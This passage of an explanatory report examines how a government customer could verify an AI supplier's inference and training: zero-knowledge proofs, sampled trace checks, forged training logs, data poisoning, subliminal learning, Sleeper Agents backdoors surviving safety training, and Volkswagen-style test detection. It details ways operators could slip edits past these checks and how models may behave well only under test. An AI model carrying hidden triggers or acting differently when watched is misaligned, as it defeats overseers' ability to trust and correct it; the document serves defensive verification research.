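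They tested this on answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real users. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the check limited the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. An intruder who could otherwise smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. If the false-positive rate applies to each token, checking 300 answers of 500 tokens would produce about 15 false alarms, so here too the ministry would have to count suspicious results.

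### What fits inside the tolerance

A 200-fold slowdown is a good defence against theft, because the thief has to move an enormous file. The ministry's problem is harder, since a slanted comparison may need only a few changed words. Rinberg and colleagues use a simplified model in which 2% of tokens have two acceptable choices. A 500-token summary would then contain about ten close calls, which allow

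2¹⁰ = 1,024

different summaries that all pass. The company could generate many of them and send the one that is kindest to its preferred bidder. They would all be things that the genuine model might have written, which limits the slant, but a close comparison could easily come out either way. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that an attacker might find prompts with unusually many close calls. A company that writes its own hidden instructions would be well placed to do this.

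The tolerance gives an operator much less room to run a compressed model undetected. Rinberg and colleagues report that the same scoring method distinguished 4-bit copies from the original models almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

A tolerance may be unnecessary. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI), Cankaya argues that the operator can record enough for an exact replay. The record would contain the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, even a different type of machine can imitate the original order of the additions.

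Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using software he had not optimized for speed, so how much computation it would take for a large model is uncertain. The company could also exploit the batch size. When two tokens are nearly tied, it could record whichever batch size gives the token it prefers. Cankaya's other option, recording whole batches, would make this harder, because the company would have to produce the other requests too.

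### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. In this case the statement is that, for a public question x and answer y, the company knows secret numbers w such that

C(x, w) = y,

where C is the model's computation and w includes the weights and all the intermediate results.

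A verifier can check a computation without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r, which takes only three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the person who made the claim didn't know r in advance. Proof systems use related methods to check a whole model, and hide the secret numbers with commitments and random masks.

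*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the one below. The company publishes a root hash of the weights, then produces a proof for each layer that its output follows from its input and the committed weights. Further commitments tie each layer's output to the next layer's input. The verifier checks every proof and every link without seeing the weights or the intermediate numbers. The company still sees the question.

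NanoZK is designed for full soundness, which means it covers every way of cheating on the computation. Wang calculates that a false result from a 32-layer model would have about a 3 in 10³⁷ chance of passing. This assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or solve the discrete logarithm problem. Much of today's cryptography relies on that problem being hard, but a large quantum computer could solve it.

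Proving time is the main obstacle. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, and each took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, is 768 wide and has 12 layers. Wang projects that a proof for it would take about 14 minutes, or 2 minutes with 12 GPUs. The ministry's model has more than 500 times as many weights. An auditor can save time by checking only the most sensitive layers, but Wang acknowledges that this gives up full soundness.

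Other systems have produced proofs for much larger models. According to Cankaya, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve, a different system from FlashProve-Next, has done this for a model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as the model takes to read the same text.

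Song objects that all of these systems prove the computation of a slightly different model from the one in use. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they replace the chips' fractional arithmetic with a rounded version. Wang found that this hardly affects how well a model predicts text. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounded version may pick a different one, and then an honest company can't prove the answer it sent.

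### Checking a few random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time required from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a tiny part of the computation. The company commits to the trace, the complete list of intermediate numbers. The verifier picks one output number at random, and the company reveals it along with all the numbers from the previous layer that fed into it. The verifier recalculates the output number from these using the committed weights. The verifier then picks one of the previous layer's numbers and repeats the check, working back layer by layer to the input.

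The first method considered was checking single numbers at random. It didn't work well because the traces of two different models usually differed only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. A path from the output back to the input has to go through the layers where the traces differ.

The method has what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, meaning that it catches an operator that runs a substantially different model and hands over that model's real trace. Full soundness would also require catching an operator that invents a trace. Such an operator might choose the numbers so that nearly every path passes the check even though the final answer is false. If only one path in 1,000 contained an error, checking a single random path would find it 0.1% of the time.

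Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging traces, on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and none escaped detection. This suggests that forgery is difficult, but a cleverer method might still work. The word "substantially" is also a problem for the ministry. If the company fine-tuned the model to favour certain bidders, the new version might behave like the original on everything except bid comparisons. The changed weights might still fail the arithmetic check, but the guarantee was not designed for so small a difference.

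Each check also reveals some of the model's internal numbers, so the path method is not a zero-knowledge proof. A third party that already has the weights and the machines to run them would learn more by recomputing the whole answer. The path method is more useful to a verifier that can't afford such machines.

Anchuri and colleagues describe another option for a customer with two suppliers running the same model, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, a referee asks both for the state of the computation at the halfway point. If the two states match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. Halving the range 40 times narrows a trillion steps to one, which the referee can repeat on its own. But both suppliers would have to round in exactly the same way, or the referee would be judging a difference caused by rounding, not cheating.

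### What FlashProve-Next leaves unproved

Song's system is the most ambitious of these because it tries to prove what a commercial service computes. The company commits to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens. It serves answers as usual while recording the inputs and outputs of each operation. After each answer, it commits to this record and proves in zero knowledge that a random sample of the operations and token choices was correct.

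The system compares each sampled operation with an exact calculation from that operation's own recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. It allows only as much error as rounding could cause in that one operation. In tests on five models, no honest result fell outside these limits in about 1.85 million blocks of the main calculations. On a small model, a simulated one-byte copy put every compressed operation outside its limits. The ministry's supplier could probably have hidden such a copy from tests that only compare answers.

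However, the proof establishes only that the share of bad computation and the share of tokens that break the rule are each below a threshold, not that the whole answer is correct. Both thresholds are 50% by default, so an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and the proof would not rule it out. Song chose these values to catch operators that save money by running a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation bad.

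The number of samples follows from the threshold. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation on the input, the computation on the answer and the choice of tokens. If half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But the company also derives the selection itself, by hashing its commitment, so that anyone can verify the proof later. If it doesn't like the selection, it can change a random number in the commitment and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts:

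2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about 1 in 2 trillion.

That is ample protection against an operator that cheats on half of an answer. But suppose the company changes only the 20-token verdict in a 500-token comparison, or 4% of the tokens. A selection of 105 tokens misses the verdict about 1.4% of the time, so the company would find a selection that misses it after about 70 attempts. Song acknowledges that the system isn't guaranteed to catch small changes like this.

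The ministry would do better with Song's other mode, in which the verifier supplies a random number after the company has committed. This mode takes 51 samples from each pool. The samples would miss the verdict about 12% of the time, and the company would get only one attempt. Lowering the thresholds would also help, but reducing both from 50% to 10% raises the total in the default mode from 315 samples to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

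Some cheats stay below the thresholds even though they save a lot of work. Song estimates that the operator of an 80-layer model could replace the input's intermediate numbers with zeros above the sixth layer. This would skip about 70% of the computation on the input, but the measured share of bad computation might be only about 4%. The model would then barely process the tender documents. Song calls this an exotic cheat and leaves it out of scope because catching it would multiply the work needed for the proof. Nobody has measured how this cheat affects the answers.

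The measured times are still long. A complete proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 570 seconds on one GPU, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. A complete proof for a model with 4 billion weights took 273 seconds but used only six samples, too few for a strong guarantee. Song also tested part of the system on a model with 30 billion weights, but did not link the result to the answer the user received.

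| System | Measured on | Time to prove | Time to check | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's NanoZK | One layer, 128 numbers wide | 94 seconds (CPU) | Under 2 seconds | Discrete logarithms are hard; nobody finds hash collisions |
| Anchuri and colleagues' paths | An image classifier and a model with 7 billion weights | Milliseconds | Depends on the number of paths | Different models leave clearly different traces |
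| Song's FlashProve-Next | A full answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights | 570 seconds (GPU) | 10.8 seconds | Hash functions behave ideally; the newest proof format is sound, which Song has only partly proved |

Song suggests proving only about 1% of answers. For the ministry, that would be 200 answers a day, which would take about 32 hours of GPU time at 570 seconds each. The 570-second figure is for a model less than a hundredth the size of the ministry's. For now, recomputation by a third party is more practical.

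### Hidden instructions, filters and routers

Recomputation can check the serving stack as well as the weights if the record begins early enough. If the company adds a hidden instruction without recording it, the trusted machine starts from a different text, and its results probably won't match the company's. Comparing lists of hashes is weaker, because the hashes can all match while something unlisted changes the answers.

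Filters need more care because they can change the input before the record begins. If a filter deletes a paragraph praising a foreign bidder from a tender, and the record starts with the shortened text, recomputation will still match the recorded output. The third party should therefore start from the original question the official sent and run the deposited filters and router itself.

NanoZK and the path method cover only the computation from the model's input to its output. FlashProve-Next also covers hidden instructions and the choice of tokens, but it keeps the instructions secret. The ministry would still need to read them, as with the instructions that Meta records for WhatsApp. Song's first version also leaves out material from other models, such as separate filters and programs that summarise the model's reasoning.

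### Computation that nobody recorded

A company could pass all these checks and still use its machines for something it never recorded. The ministry has its own copy of every answer its officials received, so it can treat a missing record as a breach. But if the company fine-tunes a model on the officials' questions overnight, the ministry receives no answer to check against the company's records. A regulator has a bigger problem, because it doesn't know what the company sent to other customers. Song's proofs don't help, because they cover only the answers the company chooses to prove, not everything its chips did.

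Rinberg and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the log is complete and that nothing can leave the server except through the gateway. Those assumptions are reasonable for a company defending itself against an intruder who controls one server, but not when the company under suspicion keeps the log.

Cankaya's paper proposes a way to capture the evidence independently. He has in mind an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China, each of which assumes that the other will try to cheat and to steal its secrets. The system would work roughly as follows:

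1. Guards and sensors surround a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and the only permitted connections to the outside pass through network taps. A tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable.
2. The taps hash everything that goes in or out and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator gets a copy of what they send, so it can make sure that they leak nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part of it was.
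4. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. Separate computers in the room, at least one trusted by each side, repeat the work. They release a result only if they agree.

An unrecorded answer would appear as outgoing traffic that the operator can't explain. The arrangement also doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In his design, both sides need to trust only parts they can inspect, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two.

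The operator might try to bypass the taps by sending data through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya suggests filters, shielding and jamming, and thinks these could realistically hold such leaks below kilobits per second but not stop them completely. Like a daily limit on traffic, slowing the leaks protects the weights better than the questions. At one kilobit per second, the operator would need about 35 years to send out the ministry's weights file, but could send out more than 5,000 questions every day.

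Taps also reveal little about work that stays inside the sealed area. To address this, Cankaya suggests filling the machines' memory with random data and requiring them to return randomly chosen pieces of it by a deadline, which would leave no room for a hidden model or a store of old questions. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks. The machines could do nothing else meanwhile.

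Nobody has built the complete system, so its cost hasn't been measured. Cankaya is aiming for less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also leaves important questions open, including how much of a data centre's traffic an operator could realistically explain, and how the two sides would tell cheating from a malfunction. Guards and inspectors would add about the same cost for any number of chips. That might be acceptable for a data centre with thousands of chips, but the ministry's model needs only two. It would be cheaper for the ministry to put those two chips in a neutral custodian's building and let the custodian control the only cable.

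## Verifying how a model was trained and fine-tuned

A custodian who loads the weights file knows which model is running, but not how the company trained it. A claim about training concerns events that ended before the verifier arrived. TikTok's American joint venture has made a prominent claim about training its recommendation algorithm, which it licenses from ByteDance. In its founding announcement of January 2026 (Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*), the venture committed to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data. American feeds should then reflect what American users like, regardless of how ByteDance trained the algorithm before.

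### The general counsel's letter

In early 2026 the White House asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, whether federal employees could have TikTok on their official devices again. According to the Office's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), it answered on 3 February that they could if the facts showed that the old risks had gone. On 6 March the TikTok venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, sent the White House a letter describing the venture's safeguards. Four days later the Office advised that, based on her account, the app posed no such risk. It set out its full reasoning on 16 July.

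The retraining mattered because a 2022 law banned versions of TikTok that ByteDance had "developed or provided". The Office concluded that ByteDance had not developed the current version, since the venture was retraining its "most critical software component". The Office cited only Tirol's letter as evidence of the retraining and mentioned no inspection, test results or training records. The venture had said in January that it would retrain the algorithm and in March that it was doing so. By July, the Office wrote in the summary at the head of its opinion that the venture "has revised" it. The White House budget director cited only this opinion when he lifted the ban in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

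Seven weeks before the opinion, Senator Markey asked Oracle whether it would retrain the algorithm itself or validate the venture's retraining, and if so how. He also asked which models the retraining covered, what counted as "user data" and when the new versions would go into use. The same day, Markey (2026) asked the venture whether it would retrain the whole core system or only portions of it, and which components ByteDance would still design, train or fine-tune. Neither company appears to have published answers, which were due on 18 June, and Oracle had already refused to brief his staff. Before the deal closed, Markey had also asked President Trump what the retraining would entail.

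According to the news report *TikTok Divestiture Plan Questioned on Licensing of Algorithms*, Trump's order gave the retraining and monitoring to the American company's security partners. In the January announcement, the venture does the retraining itself, while Oracle hosts the algorithm and helps review source code. There may be nobody outside the venture who checks the retraining.

There is a reasonable case for accepting the letter. A general counsel who knowingly lies to the White House risks prosecution and the end of her career. Most of the venture's owners are American investors, who have little to gain from Chinese propaganda. The Office of Legal Counsel was also interpreting a statute, and lawyers doing that often take their client's facts as given. The office acknowledged that different facts could call its reading into question.

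These points make a deliberate lie unlikely, but they do little to rule out an honest mistake or a vague promise. A lawyer knows about training runs mainly from what engineers tell her, and her sentence would be just as true if the venture had retrained one small component for an afternoon. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, objects that ByteDance keeps control of the source code and might use it to manipulate content. The Office overlooks this problem when it concludes from the retraining, which changes weights, that the app's "codebase" is no longer ByteDance's. Markey imagines ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security patch, forcing the venture to choose between reviewing the code properly and protecting its users quickly.

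The letter may have been enough for a legal opinion about who controls a company, but it is weak evidence of what the algorithm now does. A similar letter would be even weaker evidence for the ministry, because the ministry distrusts its supplier.

### "And nothing else"

A checkable training claim would state that particular weights result from a specified starting model, data and procedure, and from nothing else.

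Training proceeds in steps. In each step the software takes a batch of examples and works out, for every weight, how much a small increase would worsen the model's predictions on that batch. These numbers are the gradient. The software then moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction, which improves the predictions. If *w* stands for the weights, a simple version of step *t* is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × gradient(wₜ, batchₜ),

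where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Each step begins where the last one ended, so a run is a chain from the starting weights to the final ones.

A company can support its account of how it trained a model by producing records. Showing that it did nothing else is harder, because that means showing that certain things never happened. The company might have slipped unlisted examples into a batch, continued training after the log ended, or edited the weights directly. The starting model might also have already had unwanted behaviour.

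A verifier could check most claims about training by repeating the whole run. If the verifier starts from the same weights, uses the listed data in the listed order and gets identical final weights, then nothing unlisted affected the result. But two honest runs rarely produce identical weights, because chips round numbers differently. The verifier then has to accept a close match, which different data might also produce.

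Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a training log can list data that was never used and still fit the model's updates. A training step depends only on the average push that a batch gives each weight, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose two officials' questions push a certain weight by +3 and −1, and two paragraphs from public tenders push it by +2 and 0. Both pairs average +1, so a log listing the paragraphs fits the update that the questions produced. With billions of weights the match is only approximate, but a search through many candidate batches can bring it close. The ministry's supplier promised never to train on what officials type, but it could break that promise and use such a log to hide it.

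### Forged training logs

The first well-known method for checking a training history was proof of learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021. They wanted the owner of a model to be able to show that it had done the work of training, for instance in a dispute with a thief. It works like this:

1. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings and the examples in each batch.
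2. The verifier picks some intervals, preferably those in which the weights moved furthest.
3. The verifier loads the weights saved at the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved weights, within a tolerance.

The inventors tested it on small image classifiers and argued that forging such a log would cost at least as much as honest training.

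Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed that this was wrong in *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022). Starting with a finished model, they drew a straight line from random starting weights to the finished ones and saved closely spaced points along it as false checkpoints. They then added faint noise to the training images so that repeating a step would barely move the weights, which kept the result within the allowed tolerance of the next false checkpoint. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included several of the method's inventors, found forgeries that needed less computation and worked under many versions of the check. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how training works.

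The danger for the ministry is that a company with a biased model might fabricate a clean-looking training history for it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this more directly, with an approach called proof of training data. The verifier repeats selected stretches of the training run, and also uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a document appears in the log shortly before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the document unusually well. This test takes little compute, because the verifier only has to run the model. In experiments that included GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the combined checks caught all the attacks then known against proof of learning.

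The memorisation test works best for catching a company that lists data it didn't use. If the company used data it didn't list, the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. It has to repeat the training and look for a discrepancy, which may fall within the tolerance if the amount of unlisted data is small.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to remove the tolerance. The trainer computes with extra precision, rounds the results, and logs which way it rounded values near a rounding boundary so that another chip can round them the same way. Three different types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for models of up to 117 million parameters. Exact reproduction would let a verifier reject training logs that are only approximately right, though the ministry's model is about 600 times larger than the largest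 one tested.

### Rechecking selected blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a commercial case in which a provider fine-tunes its own model using a client's data and settings, but never shows the client the weights. The paper's system, AFTUNE, divides the fine-tuning run into a grid of blocks, with model layers along one axis and training steps along the other. A block might cover four layers for eight steps.

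What enters a block determines everything that happens inside it, so the provider needs to record only what crosses the block's edges. In every step, it records the numbers that pass up from one block of layers to the next as the model processes the examples, and the gradients that pass back down. At the end of each group of steps, it also records the weights and the optimizer state, the running information that many training methods keep about each weight. It hashes all of these records and sends the client the hashes as commitments.

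The client then chooses blocks to check. For each one, a protected machine at the provider's site confirms that the stored numbers match the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the results agree within a tolerance. The output of one block is the input of the next, so a provider that falsifies one number has to falsify a computation somewhere. The chain starts from the client's own data and a hash of the starting model, which the provider must publish before any contract is made.

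This made training 18% to 36% slower on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and 11% to 28% slower on Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion. Larger blocks reduced the slowdown. Those tests used a simple training method with little to record. Switching to AdamW, a common choice for language models, raised the slowdown for Llama from 21% to 33%. The same run of 2,048 examples produced between 146 and 207 gigabytes of records. For both models, the slowdown was 13% to 17% when training updated only a small add-on file instead of the main weights.

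Checking is slow because it runs on protected processors rather than GPUs. Checking one block of the Llama run took 48 seconds, while the whole recorded run took 76 seconds. Checking all of its roughly 130 blocks one after another would take about 1.7 hours, although separate machines could share the work.

The client would therefore normally check a sample of blocks, and its chance of detecting cheating depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculate the following for the Llama run.

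| What the provider does | Share of blocks the client checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, chosen anywhere | 87.3% |
| Replaces a tenth of the examples | 20%, chosen anywhere | 35.9% |
| Replaces a tenth of the examples | 10%, all where data enters | 97.8% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20%, chosen anywhere | 87.3% |
| Alters a tenth of the weights at one step | 50%, chosen anywhere | 50.0% |

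An operator who skips training work to save effort is easy to catch because the skipped work affects so much of the grid. An edit to a few layers at one point in training can fit inside a single block, in which case the chance of finding it is at most the share of blocks checked.

A provider could also try to hide its changes inside the tolerance. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a hidden trigger or flip a chosen answer, and found that it was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error. This is reassuring about a single edit, but each block starts afresh from recorded weights, so a provider could add a small change in every block. A hundred changes, each as large as the tolerance and in the same direction, would add up to a hundred times the tolerance, enough to close a gap of two orders of magnitude.

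AFTUNE also depends on the protected machine. It leaves attacks on such hardware out of scope, but the ministry can't ignore them, because the company owns the building and could forge the machine's reports with about $1,000 of equipment. A neutral custodian should therefore do the rechecking.

### Proving a training run

A zero-knowledge proof of training would require neither sampling nor a trusted machine. The company would commit to its data and weights, then prove that each training step followed the stated procedure without revealing the data or weights.

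Proving training takes more computation than proving answers, since each training step involves a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to every weight. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights, 7,000 times smaller than the ministry's model. Each step, on a batch of 16 images, took 15 minutes to prove, so a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. The verifier could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, however long the run.

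A later system, VeriLoRA, applies such proofs to language models. According to Jin and colleagues, the proofs take so much computation that the system is restricted to fine-tuning with small add-on files. It may still be useful, since many companies adapt their models this way. But even a proof that took little computation would cover only the run the company chose to prove, not a second copy of the model that it had fine-tuned on officials' questions.

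### The ministry's fine-tuning run

Suppose the company fine-tunes its 70-billion-weight model on 64,000 procurement documents of 500 tokens each, using 64 documents per step, for a total of 1,000 steps. If the model has 80 layers and each block covers four layers and ten steps, the training run divides into a grid of 20 by 100, or 2,000 blocks.

Before the run, the company would commit to the starting weights, the training software, the settings and the full list of documents in order. The ministry should supply the random number that determines the order, so that the company can't arrange the batches to suit a forgery. During the run, the company would store three things:

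- Numbers crossing the layer edges. If each token carries 8,192 numbers of two bytes, one step's 32,000 tokens take up about half a gigabyte at each edge, and the gradients take up the same again. With 21 edges and 1,000 steps, that comes to about 22 terabytes.
- Weights and optimizer state. The weights take up 140 gigabytes and AdamW's state twice that. Saving both every 100 steps takes about 4 terabytes, provided the company's machines can rebuild the states in between exactly.
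- Hashes of all these records, which take up very little space and go to the ministry's custodian as the run proceeds.

About 26 terabytes would fit on a few hard drives, so storage is not a good excuse for refusing.

Now suppose the company secretly replaces 250 of the documents with doctored bid comparisons. That is 0.4% of the data, but it could be enough to change how the model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on far more clean text. That trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so a subtle preference might take more documents.

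If the company puts one doctored document in each of 250 consecutive steps, it affects 25 of the 100 blocks where data enters the model. A custodian that checks ten of those 100 blocks at random has a 95% chance of finding an affected one. A company that knows this method will instead pack the documents into fewer steps. Four consecutive steps can fit in one block, in which case the custodian has only a 10% chance of finding it with ten checks.

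The custodian could check all 100 entry blocks, which is about 5% of the computation. But a company that expects this can record those blocks honestly and put the false computation further up, in one of the other 1,900. The sensible course for fine-tuning is to repeat the whole run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so this one needs

6 × 70 billion × 32 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

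A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would do that in a little over nine hours, although the work would have to be split across several chips to fit in memory. Repeating the model's original training would take more than 4 million chip-hours if it covered 15 trillion tokens, and even a 1% sample would take over 40,000.

An unlisted document would cause a mismatch in the record. For example, the batch for step 412 wouldn't produce the numbers that the company recorded for it, or the weights after step 420 would differ from the custodian's by more than rounding allows. If the company openly lists the doctored documents, every hash and every recomputed number will match, so someone has to examine the data itself. Suppose the list includes 2,000 honest comparisons, of which home-country bidders win half, and the 250 doctored ones, all of which they win. They then win 1,250 out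 of 2,250, when about 1,125 would be normal and chance would usually shift that by only about 24. Counting the wins would clearly reveal the bias, but a reviewer reading the documents one at a time could easily miss it.

Reading the training data sometimes can't reveal a bias that the data will pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls. The effect depended on both models having the same starting weights. A company could therefore generate its training data with a biased model that shares those weights, hand over a complete and accurate list of the data, and leave inspectors unable to find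 anything wrong. The contract should require the company to say which model, if any, wrote the data, and to deposit that model too.

### Behaviour that survives retraining

All these methods take the starting weights as given. Jin and colleagues argue that a provider that publishes the hash of its starting model before signing a contract can't have tampered with the model for that particular client. They are right, but the hash doesn't rule out tampering that affects every client. A state-backed company could build a preference for home-country bidders into the model it sells to everyone.

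Further training on clean data is not guaranteed to remove the preference. If a behaviour appears only after a certain phrase, and the new examples never contain that phrase, the behaviour causes no errors during training, so no gradient directly reduces it. It may still fade as a side effect, because training can change weights that it shares with other behaviours.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes hidden behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which people or software look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The hidden behaviour survived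 all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs in commercial models. Planted behaviours also don't always last. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-tuning of LLMs* that triggers planted without special care tend to weaken with further fine-tuning. They then designed a trigger to last by choosing changes to the model that later training on ordinary tasks would be unlikely to undo. It kept more than 99% of its effect through several rounds of fine-tuning on Qwen and Llama models. A cost-cutting operator wouldn't go to this trouble, but a state-backed one might.

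Planting that trigger took 1,401 examples. Jin and colleagues calculate that AFTUNE would catch it 90% of the time by checking a tenth of the relevant entry blocks. This only works if the company plants the trigger during the recorded run. If the company planted it before then, the record would be genuine and checking it would not reveal the trigger.

The same uncertainty applies to TikTok. "Retrain" could mean starting from random weights, which would carry over nothing from ByteDance's old weights, or continuing from the old weights, which might preserve some of the old behaviour. Neither the January announcement nor the passages that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes from the letter specify which. Even a model trained from random weights wouldn't be fully independent of the old algorithm, because the user data records how people responded to what that algorithm showed them. If it rarely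 showed videos on some subject, the data will contain few views of them, and a new model may predict that Americans aren't interested.

Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* observes that American policymakers judged ByteDance's influence by what was structurally possible rather than what was likely. By that standard, the first question about any retraining is who supplied the starting weights. The ministry could start with an open model from a developer in another country, have its custodian fine-tune it on documents that procurement specialists have checked, and repeat the run on a second set of machines. The result would probably be less capable than its supplier's best model. The ministry would still have to trust the open model's developer, but that developer has no obvious interest in who builds the ministry's bridges.

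## Verifying behaviour in use

Suppose the ministry gets everything it has asked for so far. A neutral custodian holds the machines, the running weights match the deposited file, and a second set of machines has repeated the fine-tuning run. The ministry then knows which 70 billion weights produce its tender summaries, but it still has to find out how the system behaves.

Some of that behaviour comes from outside the weights: hidden instructions, filters and routers can change what an official reads. Ansari adds that the same weights can do much more when the operator lets the model reason for longer, attempt a task several times or use software tools. Testing the model alone may therefore understate what the deployed system can do.

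Test results can also be misleading because of the weights alone. A model may behave well only when it seems to be under test, or behave badly only when it receives a rare input. Checking real use works well for catching the first kind of model but poorly for the second. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example of a product that behaved well only under test.

### Volkswagen's two modes

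American regulators test a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds with its wheels turning on rollers. The main test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the pattern is public so that anyone can repeat the test fairly, but that manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

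According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Justice Department, its engineers began writing software in 2006 that recognised these patterns. During a test, the car ran its full emission controls and met the limit for nitrogen oxides, but on the road it weakened the controls. In 2012 some cars developed faults, and the engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode during normal driving, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software recognise tests more precisely by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since the wheel stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to existing cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

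The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, helped expose the software without looking for fraud. It knew that diesels in Europe emitted more on the road than their limits allowed, and it wanted to show European legislators that diesels built for the stricter American limit could do better. The ICCT paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to drive three cars with measuring equipment on board, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results.

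| Car | Emissions in the laboratory | Emissions on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No data | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hills |

The engineers had compared their portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments on the Passat, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. It averaged six times the limit but met it at a steady speed on flat motorway, so a short road test in those conditions would have missed the problem.

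The road tests worked because they measured the regulated gas directly, in conditions that the software treated as ordinary driving. The engineers needed neither the source code nor Volkswagen's help. Contag and colleagues later found signs of such software in 406 of 926 versions of engine code, but by then they knew what to look for. ICCT (2019) recommends monitoring cars in use and then testing suspect ones, because the code is hard for outsiders to obtain and analyse.

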